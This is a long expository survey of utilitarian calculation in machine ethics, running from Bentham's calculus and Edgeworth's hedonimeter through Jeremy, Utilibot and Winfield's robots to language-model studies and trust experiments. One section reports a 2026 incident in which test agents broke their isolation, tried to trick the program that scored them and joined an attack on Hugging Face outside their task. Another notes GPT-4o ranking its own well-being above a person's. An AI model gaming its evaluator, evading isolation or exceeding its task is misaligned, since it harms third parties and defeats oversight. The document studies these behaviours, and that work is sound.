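
- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or how soon it comes
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people affected

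To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and the pains it produces for a single person, both immediately and later. Including the later ones accounts for fecundity and purity. One then subtracts the pains from the pleasures, repeats this for everyone else affected, and adds up the results.

Suppose Tom wants to practise the trumpet for an hour this evening and Ada lives next door. Bentham doesn't say how to combine the dimensions, but the obvious way is to multiply intensity (here rated from 0 to 10) by duration in hours and by probability.

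| | Tom | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| First pleasure | Playing: 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 0 |
| First pain | 0 | Noise: 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Later pleasure | A good concert: 6 × 2 × 0.5 = 6 | 0 |
| Later pain | Sore lips: 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 | Headache: 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Balance | +9 | −5 |

The total is +4, so Tom should practise. A second neighbour like Ada would lower it to −1. The table also leaves out propinquity (how soon a pleasure or pain comes), and the concert is three months away. Bentham gives no rate for discounting a delayed pleasure. If the delay halves the concert's value, the total is +1, and if it cuts the value to a fifth, the total is −0.8.

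He defended the procedure by pointing out that people already price land by how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it, and how soon. But he admitted that they never consider how intense the pleasure it brings will be, because that depends on how each owner uses it. Land prices therefore don't show how to score Tom's enjoyment against Ada's annoyance.

### Edgeworth's pleasure meter

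The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), imagined a "hedonimeter" that could supply the missing numbers. It would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve, and the area under the curve would be the person's happiness. The unit was the just-perceivable increase in pleasure, which Ng later borrowed. Three units for two hours and then one unit for four hours would total 10. A utilitarian would add up these areas for every sentient being through all future time. Edgeworth left no permanent place for propinquity, because he thought that only an imperfect intelligence values a pleasure less for being in the future.

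His contemporary William Stanley Jevons accepted mathematical reasoning about one person's pleasures but not comparisons between people. Edgeworth replied that estimates of other people's pleasure are less accurate, but that an observer can compensate by averaging many of them. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that all the observers share, and Edgeworth's own example may reflect such a mistake. He thought a wide average would prove that people who exercise "higher intellect" have a greater capacity for pleasure, which educated Victorians were already likely to believe.

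*Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) argues that Edgeworth meant to make utilitarianism an exact science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. He modelled each individual as a function that included a capacity for pleasure. He compared sharing out resources to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency, and concluded that those more capable of pleasure should get more. People may therefore get unequal shares of resources even though every unit of pleasure counts equally. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are an extreme case of the same reasoning.

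Even a perfect hedonimeter would record only the pleasure people have already had. To choose an action, a machine would also have to predict the readings that each possible action would produce.

### A plan for an ethical robot

The computer scientist James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a conference paper that came out as a book chapter in 1995, listed what a consequentialist robot would need. Apart from a way to describe the current situation, the parts match the abilities that Arbital lists for a consequentialist planner. Gips placed the ethics in the method for evaluating outcomes, which he wrote as a weighted sum:

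Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* gets, and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. As in Eigenism, the weights can express many views besides utilitarianism. Practising scores +9 if Tom is an egoist and −5 if he is a pure altruist, who counts only Ada. Equal weights give +4. If Ada counts double because she is worse off, the score is −1. Somebody also has to decide whom to include, and Gips asked whether people in terminal comas, whales and robots should count.

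He thought consequentialism looked at first like the most scientific basis for a robot's ethics. But he saw no good way to predict people's happiness in numbers that one could add or even compare, and he thought rules offered more hope. He also suggested that an ethical machine might do best as an adviser, leaving people to act on its advice.

### Jeremy, an adviser that adds

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an adviser of this kind, a program named Jeremy after Bentham that implements hedonistic act-utilitarianism. The full method multiplies the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, adds up the results for everyone affected, and picks the action with the highest total. Jeremy leaves out duration. For each action and each person, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from 2 ("very pleasurable")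 to −2 ("very displeasurable"), and one of three likelihoods, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

Suppose Ann is deciding how to celebrate Ben's birthday.

| | Party at home | Dinner out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Neighbour | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Jeremy recommends dinner. If the party would last four hours and the dinner two, the full formula would recommend the party, with a score of 4.0 against 2.6 for dinner.

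Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data. It does the arithmetic strictly, and designers can make it impartial and have it consider every possible action. But in Jeremy, the user supplies the actions, the people and the estimates. The program adds these up impartially but can't detect that someone is missing. If Ann forgets the neighbour, the party gets the highest score, 1.8.

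The scale is also very coarse. The worst possible outcome for a person scores −2, so a very likely death scores −1.6, and two people who are very likely to be mildly amused cancel it out. The lowest likelihood above zero is 0.2, far too high for the risk of a car crash. (One advantage of the narrow scale is that Pascal's mugger can offer nobody more than 2.) A better program could use finer scales, but then the user would have to decide how many mild amusements equal a death.

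Anderson and colleagues gave up on utilitarianism for a different reason. They considered it consistent, complete and potentially practical, but thought it conflicted with ethicists' intuitions because it could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to Ross's *prima facie* duties and built MedEthEx, which advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learned a rule for weighing three duties from four cases on which ethicists agreed, and the rule covered the other 14 possible cases. In one case, a man with long-standing religious beliefs refuses, because of them, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The ethicists judged that the health worker should accept his decision. A program that summed pleasure would recommend trying again if this had a reasonable chance of saving him.

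### Utilibot and the vital signs

A household robot can't keep stopping to ask its owner for estimates, so *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed taking them from measurements of the owner's body. The owner would wear a monitor that sends heart readings, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and oxygen levels to the robot. The robot would mop the floor, make tea, clean the kitchen and respond to medical emergencies. The paper is a design sketch and reports no tests.

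The design works in four stages:

1. One network of probabilities tracks the owner's health, such as the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure.
2. A second network tracks hazards in the house, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor.
3. A third combines them with the robot's possible actions and gives each outcome a utility, from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs.
4. A planner looks for the policy with the highest expected utility over a whole sequence of decisions.

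Cloos says the scale isn't arbitrary because the healthy range for each vital sign is a fact about the species. This is true of the endpoints but not of the scores between them. A temperature of 108°F scores −1,000 because it kills, but the suggested −800 for 104°F is a judgement about how bad a high fever is compared with death.

Housework causes a further difficulty because it doesn't improve anyone's vital signs. Suppose a fall counts as −300 and mopping creates a 1 percent risk of one. Mopping then has an expected utility of −3, and a robot that scored only vital signs would never do it. Cloos's planner handles such conflicts with a separate reward for finishing a task, so the robot mops if the designer sets the reward for a clean floor above 3. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk a clean floor is worth, which can't be worked out from the vital signs.

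Accurate utilities would not protect the owner from mistaken predictions either. Cloos lists giving aspirin among the "non-threatening" responses to an emergency and recommends it for strokes. But bleeding causes some strokes, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. A robot at home can't tell which kind of stroke the owner is having, so it could do harm by giving aspirin even if it correctly ranks life above death.

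The first Utilibot considers only its owner, which is surprisingly narrow for a project based on utilitarianism. Cloos planned a second version that would measure pleasure and pain, partly through a questionnaire, and a third that would consider one more person. Even the third would leave out everyone else, so it would fall far short of Bentham's "extent", the number of people an act affects.

### Robots that simulate what happens next

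Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, built robots that make their own predictions. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with an internal simulator, which models the robot, its surroundings and anything else moving nearby. Robohub reports that this "consequence engine" can simulate about 30 possible next actions every half second. The engine blocks actions with bad predicted results, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses from the rest.

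In experiments by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), a second robot stood in for a human and moved towards an area that represented a hole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall scores 10 for harm and a collision scores 3. If the first robot carries on, it is unharmed and the proxy human suffers 10. If it cuts across the proxy's path, they collide and each suffers 3. The robot puts the proxy's safety first, so it cuts across. The paper reports that the robot would sometimes compromise its own safety in this way to keep the other from harm.

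The programmers decided how bad a collision was compared with a fall, and only falls and collisions counted. The evaluation also put the proxy's safety ahead of the robot's, however much damage the robot suffered, so it wasn't a utilitarian sum. A utilitarian wouldn't object to that priority as long as the robot has no welfare and isn't too expensive to replace.

The robot did much worse when two proxies headed for the hole at once. *Ethical trap* (*New Scientist*, 2014) reported that in 14 of 33 trials the robot spent so long deciding that both fell in. In other trials it saved one, and in a few it saved both.

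The robot's ranking of outcomes was sound, since saving either proxy would have been equally good and saving one is clearly better than saving neither. The problem was that it chose afresh every half second, with nothing to keep it on course. If reaching either proxy takes two seconds, and the one that looks easier to save changes every second, the robot may never reach either. When two actions tie, Jeremy can list both and let the user pick, but a robot has to pick one and stay with it. The simplest repair would be to make it continue towards its first choice unless the other becomes better by a set margin. The same kind of resolve protected an agent from the coin-toss money pump, and a consequentialist should welcome it here because it would save more proxies.

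Winfield (2014) says in *On internal models, part 2* that he and his colleagues don't claim their robot is ethical in any formal sense, but that even minimally ethical robots could be useful. A philosopher quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, since any plausible moral theory pays some attention to consequences. This is a much weaker claim than that the robot can choose the right action all things considered. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier attempts to give real robots even limited moral principles, and one of them was Winfield's own.

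The simulator would work just as well with other values. In a later experiment, a robot predicted whether each of five actions would lead to a reward for a human or for itself. When the human moved towards the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. A robot that counted only its own rewards could use the same predictions to compete with the human.

### Learning utility from comparisons

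In all these designs, somebody has to write down how good each outcome is. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to have language models learn this instead. Their ETHICS dataset, which they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), includes a utilitarianism task made up of pairs of short scenarios. People judged which scenario in each pair was more pleasant for the person in it. The model gives every scenario a number *U*, and training adjusts the numbers so that the more pleasant scenario scores higher. The model's probability that scenario *a* is more pleasant than *b* is

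1 / (1 + *e*^−(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)))

The best model at the time got about 82 percent of the pairs right on the ordinary test and about 67 percent on a harder one. Guessing would get 50 percent on either. Current language models are far more capable, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. The task would have the same limits even if a model got every pair right.

The gaps between these utilities don't measure welfare. Suppose 99 percent of people would rather find $20 in an old coat than $10. A model that matches this puts the two scenarios 4.6 points apart. If people split 60 to 40 on whether it is worse to lose one's sight or one's hearing, the gap is only 0.4. The gap shows how predictable people's answers are, but is a poor measure of how much is at stake. Oesterheld's formula had a similar fault, since it gave preferences more weight when the evidence for them was clearer.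 A machine that added up these utilities could therefore make bad trade-offs between people even if it ranked every pair of scenarios correctly.

The task also covers only one person's welfare. If someone enjoys playing a cruel trick on a colleague, the scenario can score well, because the task leaves out the colleague's feelings. The model learns something about welfare, but the task doesn't test whether it can add up different people's welfare or count everyone equally.

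### What a working prototype proves

Jeremy's arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied the options, the people and the numbers. Winfield's robots did the harder job of predicting the results of their own actions and choosing between them in real time, but they worked in a small arena with few things to predict and looked only a short way ahead. A robot that chose among 30 actions at each of ten steps would have about 590 trillion possible sequences. At 60 simulations a second, trying them all would take over 300,000 years. Planners like the one Cloos proposed avoid much of this work by reusing calculations, but they need a model of how each action changes the world, and nobody had one for a whole household.

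A language model could now fill in Jeremy's form by itself, and might well include the neighbour whom Ann forgot, but checking its entries would be much harder. Winfield could count how many proxies fell into the hole because he had defined harm as something anyone could see. Jeremy's totals are supposed to measure pleasure, and without Edgeworth's instrument we have no comparable way to check them.

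## Tests of outcome-based reasoning in language models

Anderson and colleagues knew that Jeremy followed hedonistic act-utilitarianism because they had written its formula. A language model has no such formula to read. Any tendency it has to judge acts by their outcomes comes from training on a vast number of examples, so researchers have to test for it by experiment.

### Training models on moral theories

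In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles. Under the consequentialist constitution, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever their benefits, the virtue-based one calls for excellent judgement and character, and the subordinate one instructs the system to serve goals that humans set.

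They started with Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then repeated three steps for each constitution:

1. The helpful model answered a harmful request, such as one for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation.
2. A much larger model criticized the answer in the light of the constitution and rewrote it.
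3. The researchers trained the small model to give the rewritten answer.

Under the consequentialist constitution, the larger model generated an objection that rumours and sabotage would cause distress and break rules that support trust. It rewrote the answer to advise against the whole idea.

Each training set contained 1,000 examples, of which 500 were ordinary helpful answers and 500 concerned safety. In the broad sets, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm. In the narrow sets, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues then gave each model 240 harmful requests, five times each, and had another language model judge the responses. The original model gave harmful responses 92.1 percent of the time. The trained models did far better:

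| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

After broad training, the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest of the four. But on requests for misinformation, which the researchers had removed from the illegal-acts set, it gave harmful responses 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the deontological model. The subordinate model was the least safe overall after every kind of training, perhaps because a system that lets other people set its goals has less reason to refuse their requests.

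These requests don't distinguish well between the theories, because refusing them is right under any reasonable moral theory. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 360 statements about ethics, such as the claim that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. The table shows how often some of the models gave the utilitarian response to statements about utilitarianism and the deontological response to statements about deontology.

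| Model | Utilitarian side | Deontological side |
|---|---|---|
| Before constitutional training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75% | 56% |
| Deontological, broad | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60% | 94% |

Training a model to refuse harassment for consequentialist reasons therefore made it more utilitarian on questions that its training never raised. But the effect was uneven. After training on illegal acts alone, the deontological model took the deontological side almost every time, yet it also took the utilitarian side about as often as the original model had, so it is hard to say that it holds either theory. The other two constitutions carried over less clearly. The original model already agreed with 93 percent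 of the virtue-ethics statements, and the broadly trained subordinate model mostly hedged.

The dangers that Hendrycks and D'Alessandro describe require a system that can follow a moral argument to an extreme conclusion and then act on it. A model with seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, may be unable to do either, even if it endorses utilitarian statements. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of constitution and training set, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. They acknowledge that they used basic versions of the theories and only a couple of narrow categories.

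The consequentialist constitution was also lenient. It allows rules of thumb, "good enough" choices and extra weight for the worst off, and it lets the system set aside remote effects. The models learned by imitating written answers, so their good safety scores are not evidence against Marklund and colleagues' theorem about objectives that score outcomes.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

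Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that models had acquired without anyone choosing a theory. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options reversed, because models' answers can depend on which option comes first.

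They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these numbers to match the choices. Under their model, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model is expected to choose the one with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

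The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately as models grew larger. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, and the rate fell below 1 percent for the largest. When Mazeika and colleagues included gambles, larger models' utilities for a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. This held even when the models had to infer the probabilities themselves, as with an election. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four topics, and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average.

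These results fit the axioms of completeness and transitivity surprisingly well, but the method partly guarantees completeness because it requires an answer of "A" or "B". Even Thornley's egg owner, who prefers neither the egg nor the album, would have to pick one. If a model always answered "A", swapping the order would make it look indifferent between the two outcomes, even though its answers might not depend on them.

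A language model's preferences can fit a utility function well without being utilitarian. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how models trade lives in different countries by fitting the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They found roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also found that GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above a middle-class American's, and noted that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

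GPT-4o could be coherent without being impartial, like Robert, the hospital administrator. The shape of the curve also departs from utilitarianism. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A model that maximized expected utility on such a curve would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 10 or 1,000. A utilitarian would toss the coin, because that saves 505 people on average.

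Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a language model's utilities directly. In one experiment, they retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training set. Developers who use this method must decide whose preferences the model should have.

### Whether the preferences are stable

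An exchange rate between lives would be alarming if a model applied it in every context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested this by measuring the same model's preferences in different deployment contexts, and found that its preferences between countries shifted with the context. The paper extends the test to Mazeika and colleagues' utilities and exchange rates, using 50 outcomes that include averting a death in each of seven regions. It argues against treating such values as fixed properties of a model.

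A utility function can fit a model's answers very well even when the model's preferences are unstable in this way. Suppose a model favours Japanese lives in 95 percent of choices when the prompt contains nothing else, and American lives in 95 percent when the prompt describes a hospital in Ohio. A function fitted to either set of answers could match that set closely but would not predict the other. The 94.4 percent figure shows that models answer consistently within one kind of test. A developer who wants to know how a hospital program would rank patients has to test it in the hospital's setting.

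Other tests of models' values have similar problems. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys that compare models' values with those of different cultures. These surveys assume that a model's answers are stable, that its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it represent a given culture. Khan found significant problems with this approach, and showed that a narrow choice of experiments can give an incomplete picture. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined judgements that models make on behalf of a person who has described what she wants. It tested whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the averages of those judgements, and concluded that the judgements are not self-consistent. This result does not concern a model's own values, but it is a reason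 to doubt that a language model could fill in Jeremy's form reliably.

The link between preferences and action is also weak. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the test still measured only the models' answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. A model can therefore rank one outcome above another very consistently without the ranking giving it an incentive to act.

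### Moral dilemmas

Psychologists can measure utilitarian attitudes with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal. Four are about instrumental harm, for example that innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more people overall. A classical utilitarian should agree with both kinds.

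Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the questionnaire to 15 models. They put each statement in six ways, including with the scale reversed, and asked each version ten times. Some of the average ratings were:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
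| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

Of the 11 models that rated instrumental harm consistently, nine rejected it significantly more strongly than the public did. Most models also endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than the public, and Marraffini and colleagues describe the combination as an "artificial morality" that matches no standard theory. The stronger endorsement of beneficence was more typical of small models than large ones. GPT-4 endorsed it almost exactly as much as the public did, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro endorsed it less. The nine models tested on 90 new statements gave similar results. All these models are now several generations old.

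Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a similar reluctance to do harm in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to the preprint, they compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias, usually favouring inaction. A consequentialist has no reason to prefer inaction as such, so this is evidence that something besides outcomes influenced the models' answers.

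A second study with 490 people found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose a model answers "no" 80 percent of the time when asked whether to pull a lever that would kill one person and save five, and 60 percent of the time when asked whether to leave the lever alone. Someone who used only the first wording would conclude that the model usually opposes the sacrifice, and someone who used only the second would conclude the opposite. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a further test with more realistic dilemmas, in which the models still showed both biases and people showed neither.

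Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements can't be upheld. Their conclusion seems right for studies that used a single format. Marraffini and colleagues reversed their scales and Cheung and colleagues reworded their questions, which gives some protection, but only against the distortions they tested for.

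Results for newer models are also mixed. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a 2026 study, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered, and found context-dependent patterns rather than a general utilitarian bias. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose anyway so that they could compare its answer with people's. A user who asked for advice without insisting on a choice might have received only the refusal.

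### Models in groups

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work together, and tests of one copy may not predict what a group will recommend. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first answered alone. Copies of it then discussed the same dilemma in pairs or groups of three for six rounds, and each copy gave a final rating privately.

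Keshmirian and colleagues found that models were more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, in group discussion than alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. For example, if a model alone rated a certain sacrifice 5 or higher 30 percent of the time, it would do so about 44 percent of the time in a group. The effect appeared in all six models, though in GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. There was no significant change for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

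Human groups shift in the same direction, which earlier researchers attributed to greater sensitivity to consequences. The explanation for models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial beneficence rose across the six models overall, but when they estimated each model separately, it rose significantly in none and fell significantly in three. Acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with worse overall outcomes, which is contrary to utilitarianism. A higher "utilitarian" rating can therefore reflect nothing more than a greater willingness to break rules.

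### Agents that pursued a passing score

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from AI systems' actions rather than their answers. OpenAI was testing agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, concludes that the attack grew out of attempts to trick the program that scored the exercises. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

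This is strong evidence of consequentialist planning. The agents predicted what the scorer would accept, looked for ways to satisfy it, and took intermediate steps far removed from the original exercise. Their behaviour is hard to explain as mere repetition of what training had rewarded, because they already had a way to produce answers that would apparently have passed. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days working around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

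The agents were pursuing a passing score and not anyone's welfare, so their behaviour isn't evidence of utilitarian values. A utilitarian would have counted the harm to Hugging Face and its users and seen little benefit to outweigh it. Some agents did risk failing their own exercise to get information for the others, which looks rather like the co-operation that Regan recommends, except that Regan's co-operators share the aim of doing the most good and these agents shared an interest in beating the scorer.

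The incident doesn't show how common such planning is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the exchange of messages. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it says these agents are often unreliable.

A questionnaire about moral dilemmas would have predicted this behaviour poorly. The statements about instrumental harm are about whether one may hurt some people to help more, and a model can firmly reject them and still cause harm to raise its score. Developers who want to know whether an agent will stay within its task have to observe it on tasks in which breaking the rules would help.

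## Experiments on whether people trust utilitarian machines

A machine that always gave the right utilitarian answer would do little good if nobody took its advice. Hodgson gave a theoretical reason to doubt an act-utilitarian's word. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people distrust utilitarians, first when the utilitarian is a person and then when it is a machine.

### Trust in people who would kill one to save five

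In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told Americans recruited online about two strangers who had considered the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would kill him but save five workers. One stranger would push the man, because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other would not, because killing people is just wrong. Participants rated the second stranger more trustworthy by about one standard deviation, a large difference.

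They also played a trust game. Each participant imagined having 30 cents and could send any share to a stranger. The experimenters would multiply that amount, and the stranger could return any amount he liked. Participants sent 63 percent to the stranger who refused to push and 40 percent to the one who would push. When the game used real money and each participant met only one stranger, the figures were 59 and 40 percent.

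Everett and colleagues then varied the dilemma:

| Dilemma | Sent to a stranger who accepts the killing | Sent to a stranger who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge | 40% | 63% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | 56% | 67% |
| Divert the trolley towards one worker | 59% | 53% |
| Stab a trapped soldier who faces death by torture | 64% | 51% |

The difference in the third row was not statistically significant, although 73 percent of participants would have diverted the trolley themselves. So people weren't simply trusting whoever took the majority view. Everett and colleagues think people look for partners who respect others and don't use them as tools. Stopping a trolley with a man's body uses him, whereas the worker on the side track dies as a side effect. The soldier begged his leader not to leave him to the enemy, so killing him arguably respected his wishes. (It also reduced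 suffering, which would appeal to a utilitarian, so that case is harder to interpret.)

Participants who would have pushed the man themselves showed no consistent preference for either stranger. In another experiment, participants judged strangers who favoured pushing to be less immoral if the strangers said the decision had been very hard, but didn't send them significantly more money. An AI system that expressed anguish over its recommendations might likewise seem less immoral without persuading anyone to rely on it.

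The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's online record of replications lists one successful replication. As its title indicates, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) disputes how general the result is. In a conversation published as Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the distrust by saying that someone who takes a consequentialist position might, in some circumstances, decide to break the rule when dealing with you.

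### Harming some people and caring about everyone

The footbridge dilemma tests attitudes to instrumental harm (hurting some people to help more) but not to impartial beneficence (caring about strangers as much as friends), the other half of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Among ordinary people, the two attitudes are only weakly related.

In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested separately how endorsing instrumental harm and impartial beneficence affected trust in leaders, with 23,929 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three dilemmas concerned instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Two concerned impartial beneficence, such as whether a country should send medicine wherever people need it most or keep it for its own citizens. Participants rated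 how much they trusted leaders who took each side. They also voted for someone to control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. In both the ratings and the votes, participants trusted leaders less for endorsing instrumental harm and more for endorsing impartial beneficence.

A leader who accepts instrumental harm might sacrifice anyone, so everyone has reason to be wary of her. The effect of impartiality depends more on the relationship. We expect friends to put our needs before a stranger's, but an official who weighs everyone's needs equally is less likely to favour her cronies. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018), which reports four studies, supports this explanation. Participants considered people who endorsed impartial beneficence worse friends but better political leaders.

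The benefit to leaders may be smaller than the UNICEF vote suggests, because someone who would send medicine abroad seems especially likely to pass on money meant for needy children. But the ratings showed the same pattern. For AI, the results suggest that people might want impartiality from a program that assigns doctors to towns but dislike it in a household robot, as Harriet would if her robot left for Somalia.

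### Human and artificial advisers

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas and said what they would do. They then read advice from two human experts or two AI systems, one appealing to the greater good and the other to a duty not to kill.

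In one dilemma, the killing was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. In the other, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the killing was a means, but more when it was a side effect. Participants were also more likely to favour the sacrifice themselves when the killing was a side effect (70 percent) than when it was a means (42 percent).

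The second experiment, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect cases with choices about impartial beneficence. In one, a man could either give his savings to a malaria charity that would save many children or use them to help buy a guide dog for his son's classmate. Participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less on both kinds of dilemma, but only 22 percent favoured the impartial choice, so those advisers usually recommended something participants disagreed with.

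Myers and Everett therefore estimated how much each factor affected trust after allowing for agreement. They class an effect of 0.3 as small to medium, and positive numbers mean more trust.

| Dilemmas | Adviser is human | Advice is non-utilitarian | Participant agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, killing as a means | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| First experiment, killing as a side effect | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
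| Second experiment, killing as a means | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Second experiment, impartial beneficence | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.49 |

Agreement is a scale and the other two factors are either-or, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the distrust of utilitarian advice seems to come from disagreeing with it. A small penalty remained for advice to kill, and none for advice to help strangers. (The paper pairs that last result with a test statistic far too large for its p-value, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

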